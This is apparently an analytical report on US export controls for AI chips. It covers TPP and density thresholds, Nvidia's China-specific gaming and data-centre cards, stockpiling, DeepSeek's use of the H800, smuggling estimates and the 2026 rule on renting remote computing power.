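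Companies can describe their products however they like, but those that also sell data-centre chips have a financial reason not to cheat a test of this kind. Data-centre customers pay several times as much for similar silicon because they want support, warranties and software licences that match their use. A company that sold gaming cards to them openly would lose both the exemption and the higher price. The test is weaker further down the supply chain, because the note does not specify which seller's marketing counts, and a small workshop that fits gaming cards with server coolers has no data-centre sales of its own to protect.

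### The notice

BIS created Licence Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for gaming cards at or above 4,800. Without it, the RTX 4090 would have faced a presumption of denial for China, like the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* extends NAC to everything in 3A090 and 4A090 except data-centre items that meet paragraph a. The exception therefore covers both gaming cards at or above 4,800 and the weaker data-centre chips in paragraph b. The marketing test, which takes gaming cards below 4,800 out of the entry altogether, also makes those at or above 4,800 eligible for the exception, though they remain controlled.

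The exporter has to give BIS 25 days' notice of the sale, so that officials can require a licence instead. The gaming trade should have to file far fewer notices under NAC than the computer trade did in the late 1990s. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* says the requirement applies to "a small number of high-end gaming chips", and in 2023 the RTX 4090 was the only Nvidia gaming card subject to it.

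The notice applies to sales to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, and to companies with headquarters there, wherever the goods are sent. A sale to a gaming café in Dubai that belongs to a Chinese chain therefore requires notice. Exporters need no notice for the other countries where the 2023 rule required a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this clearer in April 2024, when it corrected errors in the rule and gave the route without notice its own name, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*, a bulletin for exporters, explains the difference between the two routes.

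In principle, then, the RTX 4090 could still be exported to China. The notice suits an exporter shipping a known quantity to a known customer, but it works badly for consumer goods, because a distributor supplies hundreds of shops that do not know their customers, and because officials can block any sale they are notified of. Nvidia evidently preferred to sell a card that needed no notice, and made one with 11 per cent fewer cores.

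### The autumn of 2023

Nvidia's filings show that the position was unclear at first. On 17 October 2023, the day BIS released the rule, the company told investors that the new licensing requirements affected products including the A100, the H100 and the RTX 4090. A week later, it reported that the government had made the rule, which was due to take effect on 17 November, effective immediately for data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The RTX 4090 was not on this list, so exporters could send it to China as before until mid-November, after which they had to give notice.

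Chinese shopkeepers could have read that week that the United States had banned the RTX 4090, that it had exempted consumer products, or that the ban was already in force. Each of these reports was partly wrong. One commenter on the 2022 rule had warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that firms confused by a complex rule "over-comply" and stop trade that it allows. The bureau did not accept that only a handful of experts could follow its rules, but it simplified the calculation in 3A090 in response. The RTX 4090 case suggests that the commenter had a point, since even the manufacturer's first description did not distinguish the card, which needed a notice, from chips that needed a licence.

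Sellers in China withdrew listings within days, and the Chinese press and hardware sites reported asking prices of around 20,000 yuan, and some much higher, for a card with a list price of 12,999. These sellers had little stock, so their asking prices are weaker evidence of what buyers paid. By December the card also cost more than $2,000 in many American shops, about a quarter above list, although buyers there did not need a licence.

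The rule is the obvious cause of the Chinese spike, because the timing fits to the day. How it raised prices is harder to tell, and several things happened at once:

- Dealers had a month to import cards before the notice requirement began. The Bureau of Industry and Security had refused longer delays for the 2022 controls because buyers in China would have used six months to stockpile. For gaming cards, the 30 days allowed the same thing on a smaller scale.
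- Chinese AI companies lost the A800 and H800 in the same week, and some turned to gaming cards for their servers. Part of the demand therefore came from buyers whom the rule was aimed at.
- Singles' Day, the largest sale of the Chinese retail year, fell on 11 November, so shops had reasons to hold stock back.

A worldwide shortage of AI hardware could explain the rise in American prices, and so could dealers buying cards abroad to resell in China. Panic among Chinese shops would not explain it by itself. Prices alone cannot separate the first two causes. If AI firms caused the shortage, gamers were competing with the very buyers BIS had in mind.

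For players in China, the shortage ended with a slightly worse card, the RTX 4090D. Nvidia gave it the same list price as the original card, 12,999 yuan, so buyers paying list price paid about 12 per cent more per core, a real but modest cost of over-inclusion.

### The RTX 5090 and its Chinese versions

Nvidia's next top card, the RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025 with 21,760 cores running at 2.41 GHz. Its TPP is about 6,700, 40 per cent above the limit, and its die is about 750 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 8.9. To sell the card in China under the marketing test, Nvidia had to cut its TPP by more than a quarter.

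The RTX 5090D keeps the core count and clock speed of the RTX 5090, but Nvidia rates its AI performance at 2,375 trillion operations a second, against 3,352 for the original. Both ratings use very short numbers and count operations that are skipped because they involve zeros. The ratio between them implies a TPP of about 4,750 for the 5090D, which gives a density of about 6.3 on that die. This card, too, is therefore outside the entry only because Nvidia did not design or market it for data centres.

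This approach suits players better than the RTX 4090D does. Games depend mostly on the ordinary cores, so a player in China gets nearly the full card, while someone who wants it for AI loses the arithmetic that AI needs. This brings the regulated product closer to the purpose of the rule than anything in the text of 3A090 does. However, Nvidia is restricting a chip that is physically capable of more, so the approach's effectiveness depends on how well the restriction resists tampering.

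In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the card in China with a version that has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a quarter less memory bandwidth, the speed at which the processor reads its memory. Neither TPP nor density measures memory, so the published limits cannot explain the change. The most likely reason is an April 2025 letter, disclosed by Nvidia, in which the US government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links. Officials can add such conditions by writing to one company, so other sellers may not know the exact limits.

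### The five countries added in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Singapore and four other countries to the licence requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) points out that the rule did not change the technical limits. Gaming cards below the 4,800 performance limit, such as the RTX 5080 and RTX 5090D, are therefore still outside the entry and do not need a licence for any of the five countries because of their performance. The entry does cover the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, as well as complete gaming computers that contain them.

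The cards are made in Asia, but this makes little difference to whether US controls cover them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

The requirements for exporting an RTX 5090 to Singapore depend on the buyer. If the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the exporter needs no licence, but Greenberg Traurig explains that it must send BIS a monthly report listing each shipment's product name, TPP, quantity and parties to the sale. If the parent is Chinese, the NAC exception as it stood before the change would require a notice, because it depends on the company rather than the destination.

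It is unclear whether a supplier needs a licence to ship gaming cards to an ordinary Singaporean shop that sells to local players. NAC does not apply, because the shop has no link to China or another embargoed country. In its summary of the 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names only one exemption for the five countries, for companies headquartered in the United States, and on that wording the supplier needs a licence. ACA, the exception that requires no notice, might still apply, but BIS wrote it for the destinations covered by the 2023 rule, which included none of the five. Holland & Knight lists two other exceptions, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, among those the 2026 rule removed. This suggests that ACA survives but does not show that it now covers the five countries.

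If ACA extends to the five countries, the shop's supplier needs neither a licence nor a notice. If it does not, a player in Singapore is worse off than one in Shanghai, because the Singaporean supplier must wait for case-by-case review while the Shanghai supplier can ship the same card on 25 days' notice. BIS is unlikely to have intended that result, since it added Singapore because of the risk that chips would move on to China. Exporters should check the amended text of § 740.8 before shipping.

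### Should the rule cover such cards?

The argument for covering gaming cards is partly that three RTX 4090s have a combined TPP of 15,855, almost exactly that of one H100, and together listed at under $4,800, a small fraction of the H100's price. They also have 72 gigabytes of memory between them, compared with the H100's 80. But they exchange data slowly, at about 64 gigabytes a second each through their slots, compared with 900 for the H100's links. Like the clusters of the 1990s, they are therefore good for separate tasks, such as running copies of a smaller model for many users, but poor for training a very large model.

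The Bureau of Industry and Security has a better reason to include gaming cards under its 2026 rule than it did in 2023. It said then that it was concerned about chips that can train the most advanced models, and gaming cards are poorly suited to that. The 2026 rule refers to "training or running" advanced models, and gaming cards are better at running models than training them.

The main argument against covering gaming cards is scale. The same rule treats remote access to computing power as significant above 12 million TPP, which is about 1,800 RTX 5090s. One card is far below that, and a rule based on each card's speed does not distinguish a buyer of one card from a buyer of 1,800. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) made a similar objection to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. It said the rule covered mainstream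 products, including consumer ones, "regardless of use case or cluster size". SIA represents the companies that sell these products, and the government never enforced the rule, so nobody could observe its effect on card sales. But SIA's point about cluster size is correct for any rule that depends on the speed of a single chip.

Gaming cards also fit the 1995 Stanford study's description of hardware that a government cannot track. They are small, cheap, made in large numbers and sold through layers of resellers. A licence requirement for such goods will mostly restrict law-abiding firms, while a smuggler can carry several cards in a suitcase.

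The control also withheld little computing power from AI developers in China at first. Nine RTX 4090Ds have the same combined TPP as eight RTX 4090s, so a Chinese firm that could not get the original needed about one-eighth more cards. The gap is wider for the RTX 5090, where it takes seven of the Chinese version to match five originals, because the product got faster while the limit stayed at 4,800. As cards keep getting faster, the limit will eventually cover cheaper ones too. The TPP of the second card in Nvidia's range rose 15 per cent in one generation, from 3,119 in the RTX 4080 to about 3,600 in the RTX 5080. Two more rises of that size would take it to about 4,800.

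## How do chip makers and buyers work around a performance threshold with other hardware?

Nvidia altered the RTX 4090D to stay below a US limit. When it went on sale, the company had already been selling modified data-centre chips in China for a year. Chinese buyers stocked up before rules took effect, bought larger numbers of weaker chips, put gaming cards into servers and wrote software that needs less hardware. Most of this was lawful. These workarounds differ in how much computing power they provide and how easily a regulator can stop them.

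### Slower links on the same chip

In August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best chips in China. Fortune (2023) reports that this immediately put $400 million a quarter in sales at risk. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first version of 3A090 and worded its link condition to cover chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed data rate.

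BIS tested the links because chips training a large model must keep exchanging partial results. The model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. Fast links therefore matter most for training large models, which was BIS's concern, and hardly at all for a task that fits on a single chip.

The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Its replacement for China, the A800, had 400, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Nvidia said that the new chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", a reply to the word "programmable" in the rule. It also said that production had begun in the third quarter. Nvidia's fiscal third quarter ended on 30 October 2022, so production began, at the latest, about three weeks after BIS published the limit. At least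 two large Chinese server makers were soon offering the A800, one of them in a product previously advertised with the A100.

Nvidia also made a version of the H100 for export to China, called the H800, with slower links between chips. In March 2023, Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reported that Nvidia had cut the link speed by about half. Nvidia would not disclose the new speed, so the article estimated it at 300 gigabytes a second. That estimate was too low, as engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that used the chip, later gave the figure as 400. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, were all H800 customers.

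The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) noted that Nvidia made these cuts without changing peak processing performance. The table gives the figures for both pairs and for the next chip, the H20, based on Nvidia's specifications and its chips' die areas.

| Chip | Links (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 80 | 2,039 |
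| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 80 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 96 | 4,000 |

### What the 2023 rule closed

In October 2023, BIS made two changes to 3A090 that dealt with different problems. It removed the link-speed criterion and added a density threshold. Officials conflated the two when they explained the rule to reporters. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* reports that officials said the new density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. Removing the link-speed criterion was enough to bring both chips under the control, because their TPP is above 4,800.

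The density test closed a route that no company had yet used on any scale. A chip with a quarter of the H100's circuits would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, so under the 2022 rule Nvidia could have sold it in China with links of any speed. Four of them would have equalled an H100. Paragraph a.2 covers the smaller chip because it has the same density as the full one, 19.4. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it added the test to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", and its press release called the test a way to "preempt future workarounds".

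A designer can still avoid the density limits by cutting the H100 into ten pieces, because each would have a TPP of 1,582 and the limits begin at 1,600. Nvidia built the L2, with a TPP of 1,544, to stay below the same floor. It also prepared the L20, with a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.1, for buyers in China, and the H20 was the third chip in the series. All three are less than 4 per cent below a limit, which is the 1,600 floor for the L2, the density limit of 3.2 for the L20, and the TPP of 2,400 at which paragraph b.1 begins for the H20.

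Officials had meant paragraph b to let them monitor what they called "gray-zone" chips, which exporters could ship to China after giving notice. Nvidia designed all three chips to fall below paragraph b, so nobody had to notify BIS. Adding a milder tier below the strict one had led Nvidia to design chips just under the mild limit instead of just under the strict one. This still reduced performance substantially, since the H800 had the full speed of an H100 and the H20 has 15 per cent of it.

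After regulators dropped the link condition, Nvidia no longer gained anything by slowing the links, and the H20's links run at the same 900 gigabytes a second as the H100's.

### The H20 and the missing measure

The H20 is slow at arithmetic but quick at fetching data from its memory. That combination suits running trained models, one of the main uses of AI chips.

A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory and then multiply and add once with each. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters occupies 70 gigabytes and requires about 140 billion operations per token. The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it finishes this arithmetic in about half a millisecond. It reads memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, so reading the parameters takes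 17.5 milliseconds. The processor is therefore idle about 97 per cent of the time, and a faster one would barely reduce the time per token.

When a chip serves one user, memory bandwidth limits its speed. The H20 can produce at most about 57 tokens a second (4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB per token), and the H100 at most 48. The H20's maximum speed on this task is therefore 19 per cent higher, although its rating under the rule is 15 per cent of an H100's.

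The H20's advantage shrinks as a company serves more people at once, because the chip can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. On the same figures, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at nearly 300. Real services do not easily reach such numbers, because the chip must also store a record of each conversation. With this model loaded, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for these records and the H100 has 10. The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to process a long question or document, because the chip can process all the input tokens together after reading the parameters once, so the time depends mainly on arithmetic speed.

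Training a model places demands on hardware more like those of having it read a document than those of having it write an answer. The H20 is therefore a poor training chip for its size, as BIS intended in 2023, but a good one for running models.

Processing speed is growing faster than memory, so memory is increasingly the scarce part. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. At those rates, speed rises almost fivefold in the time memory bandwidth doubles.

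The government has responded with measures other than the main thresholds. In December 2024, BIS began to require licences for stacks of high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but not for stacks already packaged with a processor, as in the H20. The April 2025 letter to Nvidia required a licence for the H20 itself, though by August the government was granting some licences. The case-by-case review of January 2026 sets ceilings of 21,000 on TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second on memory bandwidth, but neither affects chips outside 3A090.

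### Making up the difference in numbers

A buyer who cannot get an H100 can buy several H20s. The H100's performance score of 15,824 is 6.7 times the H20's 2,368, so it takes seven H20s to match one H100 in peak speed. Matching the best US chip in the comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues takes 24 H20s.

What this costs depends on the job. For writing answers, one H20 can stand in for one H100, as the arithmetic above suggests. For training, the buyer pays in several ways:

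- Money. Distributors in China quoted roughly $12,000 to $15,000 for an H20 in early 2024. Seven would cost $84,000 to $105,000, about three times the usual price of an H100 in that period.
- Power. Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts and the H100 at up to 700. Seven H20s draw 2,800 watts, four times as much. The extra electricity is about 18,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or around $1,500 at eight cents each, which is small beside the price of the chips. Finding a site with four times the power supply may be harder than paying the bill.
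- Networking. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, which exchange data quickly among themselves and several times more slowly with other servers. Matching one server of eight H100s takes 54 H20s, which fill seven servers. Traffic that stayed inside one machine now has to cross the slower network.
- Breakdowns. Meta, training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, the same run on H20s would stop about every half hour.

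Lost engineering time is the hardest of these to price. Engineers have to divide the model into more pieces and keep more chips busy at once, and as the number of pieces grows, the actual speed falls further below the chips' combined peak speed. The multiple of seven is therefore a minimum for training.

Nothing in 3A090 stops a company from combining many weaker chips. The rule adds up the chips on one circuit board, but not the boards in a server or the servers in a room. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to monitor and control AI hardware, Ansari (2026) observes that export controls assume restricted buyers can be prevented from aggregating weaker chips, but do not themselves provide the means to prevent it. GAO reached a similar view of clusters in 2000.

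US rules contain one limit on clusters. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence for items that they know are bound for a "supercomputer" in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines this as a system with at least 100 petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. The H20 does about 20 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them in that space would count as a supercomputer. The limit is awkward to apply. An owner can spread the servers over a larger hall, and one commenter told BIS that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade a system after the sale, soon making the supplier's end-use statement out of date.

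### Gaming cards in servers

Some Chinese workshops replace the coolers on gaming cards with slim ones that fit a server, then sell the cards for AI work. The conversion is attractive because gaming cards have fast memory. An RTX 4090 reads its memory at about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so three of them come close to an H100 at serving small models to users, as long as each model fits in one card's 24 gigabytes.

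Gaming cards are slow at moving data between cards, partly because Nvidia restricts how they do it. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, explain that Nvidia's data-centre chips can read each other's memory directly, while gaming cards have to pass data through the server's main processor. Nvidia imposes this restriction in its driver software rather than in the silicon. In 2024 a small American company, Tiny Corp, published a modified driver that lets RTX 4090s communicate directly. This removes part of the difference between gaming and data-centre cards, although the gaming cards' expansion slots are still slow.

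Substituting gaming cards for data-centre chips matters more for small operators than for large ones. In a 2025 report on building enforceable rules into AI chips (*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*), Onni Aarne and James Petrie note that gaming cards are arguably better value, yet major companies do not use them at scale, for legal and practical reasons. A buyer who tried to collect enough of them for a very large model would also attract attention, since that would take a noticeable share of the world's supply. They conclude that governments could probably exempt consumer cards. That conclusion fits a policy aimed at the largest models much better than it fits the 2026 rule's concern about running advanced ones.

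### Buying early

Buyers who expect a limit can stock up before it applies, which is why BIS refused to delay the 2022 rule. CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on stockpiles and less advanced chips after October 2023, at least in the short term.

Chinese companies acquired much of their chip stockpile during the year when the A800 and H800 could be legally exported to China. According to press reports in August 2023, four large Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Of that, $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for deliveries in 2024. The October 2023 rule then covered the chips that Nvidia had not yet shipped.

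Buyers seem to have stockpiled the H20 too. Gupta and colleagues predicted in November 2024 that talk of restricting it would lead to more stockpiling. Reports in spring 2025 put Chinese orders for the first three months of the year at $16 billion or more, and Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in its quarter to late April before the licence letter stopped shipments. At $13,000 each, that is about 350,000 chips, with the combined peak speed of some 53,000 H100s. Besides fearing a ban, companies needed chips to run DeepSeek's models, which had become very popular in January.

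Stockpiled chips fall behind new ones quickly. If speed doubles every 1.43 years, the best chips of October 2023 have about a quarter of the speed of the best chips three years later. A firm that bought enough of them can still train large models for years, but each year it needs more of them to match a competitor who buys new ones. Buying early delays the effect of a control by a few years and weakens it, but does not remove it.

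### DeepSeek's H800s

In December 2024, DeepSeek published a language model called V3 that performed about as well as leading American models on many standard tests. V3's technical report says the company trained the final version on 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many readers missed DeepSeek's statement that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments.

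DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level software to get round the H800's slow links. They set aside 20 of the 132 processor groups on each chip to manage traffic between servers, and scheduled the exchange of data to overlap with the calculations. They also reduced the amount of arithmetic by building V3 as a "mixture of experts", a model divided into specialised parts, only some of which are used for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Much of its training used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

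Meta spent about 30.8 million H100-hours training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, eleven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used to train on a similar amount of text. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, while DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion, which is also an elevenfold difference. The design of DeepSeek's model can therefore account for most of the savings, and a company with H100s can use the same design.

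DeepSeek's success with the H800 is strong evidence that the 2022 rule used the wrong measure, but it is little evidence about the 2023 rule. That is a narrower lesson about export controls than the case seemed to offer in January 2025, when investors briefly wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off Nvidia's market value. The H800, which was legal to buy until October 2023, has the full arithmetic speed of an H100 but slower links between chips, a handicap that good engineers could overcome. BIS had already reached the same conclusion and changed the rule 14 months before V3 appeared. The 2023 rule cut the speed of the legal alternative, the H20, to 15 per cent of the H100's. The same run would have taken about 13,700 H20s for the same 57 days, assuming no loss from using more chips.

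The report also doesn't establish how much hardware DeepSeek has, because it describes only one training run. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and DeepSeek later acknowledged that it had used A100s in preparatory work. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. He may have had his own reasons for saying so, but the remark suggests that DeepSeek's software had not made the chips unnecessary.

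### "Whack-a-Chip" and the claim of futility

In a paper subtitled "The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls", Gupta, Walker and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, made the most direct case that the whole approach fails. Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 52 billion active parameters that the Chinese internet company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent wrote in the project's documentation that it had trained the model on H20s.

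The three researchers then checked how far the published code supports this. They worked by elimination:

1. The training scripts use a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out AMD's.
2. The code calls for a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported only since its 2020 generation, which rules out older chips.
3. The scripts turn on direct memory access between chips over a type of network common in data centres, with eight chips to a server. Nvidia allows this only on data-centre models, which rules out gaming cards.

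That leaves a handful of recent data-centre chips, including the A100, the H100 and the H20. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code cannot narrow the list further, so the claim that Tencent used H20s depends on Tencent's word. The company had no obvious reason to name a weaker chip than the one it used, unless it wanted to hide its use of a restricted one.

They add that Tencent had openly reported using A100s for an image model, and that a team connected with it had used eight H100s for a video-game model. This shows that Chinese developers had access to restricted chips, but not how they got them. Tencent could have bought the A100s lawfully before the controls, and the team could have rented the H100s.

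Gupta and colleagues attribute Tencent's success to software. Besides the mixture-of-experts design, Tencent used shorter number formats and a Microsoft library that splits a model across many chips. From this, they conclude that better software can overcome any threshold defined by hardware performance, and that lowering the limit would only restart the cycle.

Gaps in the paper's evidence weaken its inference. It gives the H20 three-quarters of the H100's performance, a figure taken from a hardware news site. By the measure in the rule the H20 has 15 per cent, and three-quarters is plausible only for work that depends on memory. This makes Tencent's result more impressive as engineering, but it also means that the rule imposed a handicap about five times as large as the paper's figure implies. The more serious gap is that the paper does not report how many H20s Tencent used or for how long.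 A firm can make up for slow chips with clever software or by buying seven times as many, and nobody can tell which Tencent did without those numbers. The paper's standard for "state-of-the-art" is also a comparison with other openly released models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's previous model, and not with the strongest commercial ones.

Aarne and Petrie disagree with both parts of the futility argument. On hardware, they say that the October 2023 definition "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", and that smuggling therefore replaced legal workarounds. That is mostly right for training but too generous for running models, since the H20 remained legal for another 18 months and was in some respects the better chip. Gupta and colleagues list stockpiling, black-market purchases and renting as ways Chinese firms get restricted chips. Firms would not go to that expense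 if software had made the chips they could lawfully buy good enough. The evidence Gupta and colleagues collected is more consistent with a control that firms partly evade but that still constrains them than with a futile one.

Aarne and Petrie argue that more efficient software helps everyone. A technique that lets a company with few chips match the previous best model usually lets a company with many chips train a better one, so both advance and the gap persists. DeepSeek's savings illustrate this, since competitors could read its report and copy its methods.

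This reply works if the controls are meant to keep a lead, but much less well if they are meant to deny a particular capability. Suppose a model of a certain quality is enough to improve a missile's guidance. Once better software makes that model possible on 10,000 H20s, it does not help the United States much that its own companies have something better. Aarne and Petrie answer that those with more computing power can use it to build defences, which assumes that defence keeps up. BIS has stated both aims. In 2022 it wrote of restricting China's access to computing for weapons design, and in 2023 its officials spoke of slowing China's progress towards the next generation of models.

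Gupta and colleagues suggest that the US government list the uses of AI that threaten public safety, set a benchmark for each, and train models on restricted hardware to see how well they do. These tests would show directly whether a given limit keeps a dangerous capability out of reach, which TPP cannot do. However, the results would depend on the testers' skill, and DeepSeek's engineers got more out of the H800 than BIS could have planned for when it wrote the 2022 rule.

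## Can a rule reach rented computing power without catching ordinary cloud business?

Renting computing power avoided two problems with buying chips, which were that stockpiled chips age and weaker chips are needed in larger numbers. A company in Shanghai that could not import an H100 could log in to one in Malaysia, run its software there and download the result. Export lawyers generally treated this as lawful until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule began to require a licence for large arrangements of this kind. Under that rule, the need for a licence depends on both what is in a data centre and who uses it. The users include car makers, game studios and online shops as well as AI laboratories.

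### Why renting was lawful

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave a country. In January 2009 BIS advised that they did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it confirmed the advice in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who rents capacity receives results while the chip stays where it is. BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

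BIS gave this advice long before anyone trained a language model on thousands of chips, and its later rules did not clearly withdraw it. From October 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this wording did not expressly cover a customer who only used the chips remotely. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited some renting, but BIS never enforced it.

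Renting suits model training well because the customer sends the data once, waits some weeks and downloads the finished model. Distance also adds little delay when the model answers questions, since a signal travels from Shanghai to Malaysia and back in a few hundredths of a second. Renting gives the customer use of the restricted chip itself, so its engineers don't need the software DeepSeek wrote to work around the H800's slow links.

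Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. These rankings overstate Chinese demand because American cloud companies have also built data centres in the region, and Nvidia has told investors that many customers use Singapore only as a billing address. Still, The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) relays a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before a rule arrived, just as they had stocked up on H20s the year before.

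### Chips that went to China

Moving the chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a data centre company that buys thousands of chips and has Chinese customers is sending the chips to China or renting out access to them.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, is the most prominent example. The Tech Portal reports that it bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. US officials suspect it of diverting some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected its sites before the Justice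 Department took over the lead in a criminal inquiry. Singapore and Malaysia are separately investigating whether servers or chips that passed through Malaysia went somewhere other than their declared destinations.

Courts have dealt with smaller cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They did not charge the company, and the charges have not been proven in court.

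Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators found, so any total is an estimate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gives a much higher total. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of its findings, reports the firm's claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China.

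Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so the 1.5 gigawatts in the SemiAnalysis estimate would power nearly 1.2 million H100s. The number would be lower for newer chips, which use more power. At $30,000 a chip, Megaspeed's $4.8 billion would have bought about 160,000. Even if all of them had gone to China, they would account for only about a seventh of the SemiAnalysis figure. Either many other suppliers were involved or the estimate is too high, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which.

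### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since a company barred from buying the chips should not be able to use large numbers of them remotely. The rule refers to "SI semiconductors" because US documents now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for artificial intelligence, following Executive Order 14434.

An exporter needs a licence to send chips or servers covered by 3A090 or 4A090 to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is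 highly probable. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that export law already regulates. The operator then needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. This lets BIS regulate renting without calling it an export. WilmerHale notes that the duty falls on whoever holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

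Data centres that were already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a data centre would be breaking without a licence. The threat is mainly to the data centre's supply of new chips, which matters a great deal because its equipment becomes outdated in a few years.

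### The sum behind 750 chips

Calculated from the H100's TPP of 15,824, the limit is a little above the usual figure of 750 chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

For newer hardware, National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips to pass the limit, 223 of the later B300 chips, or four of Nvidia's racks that combine 72 B300s into one machine.

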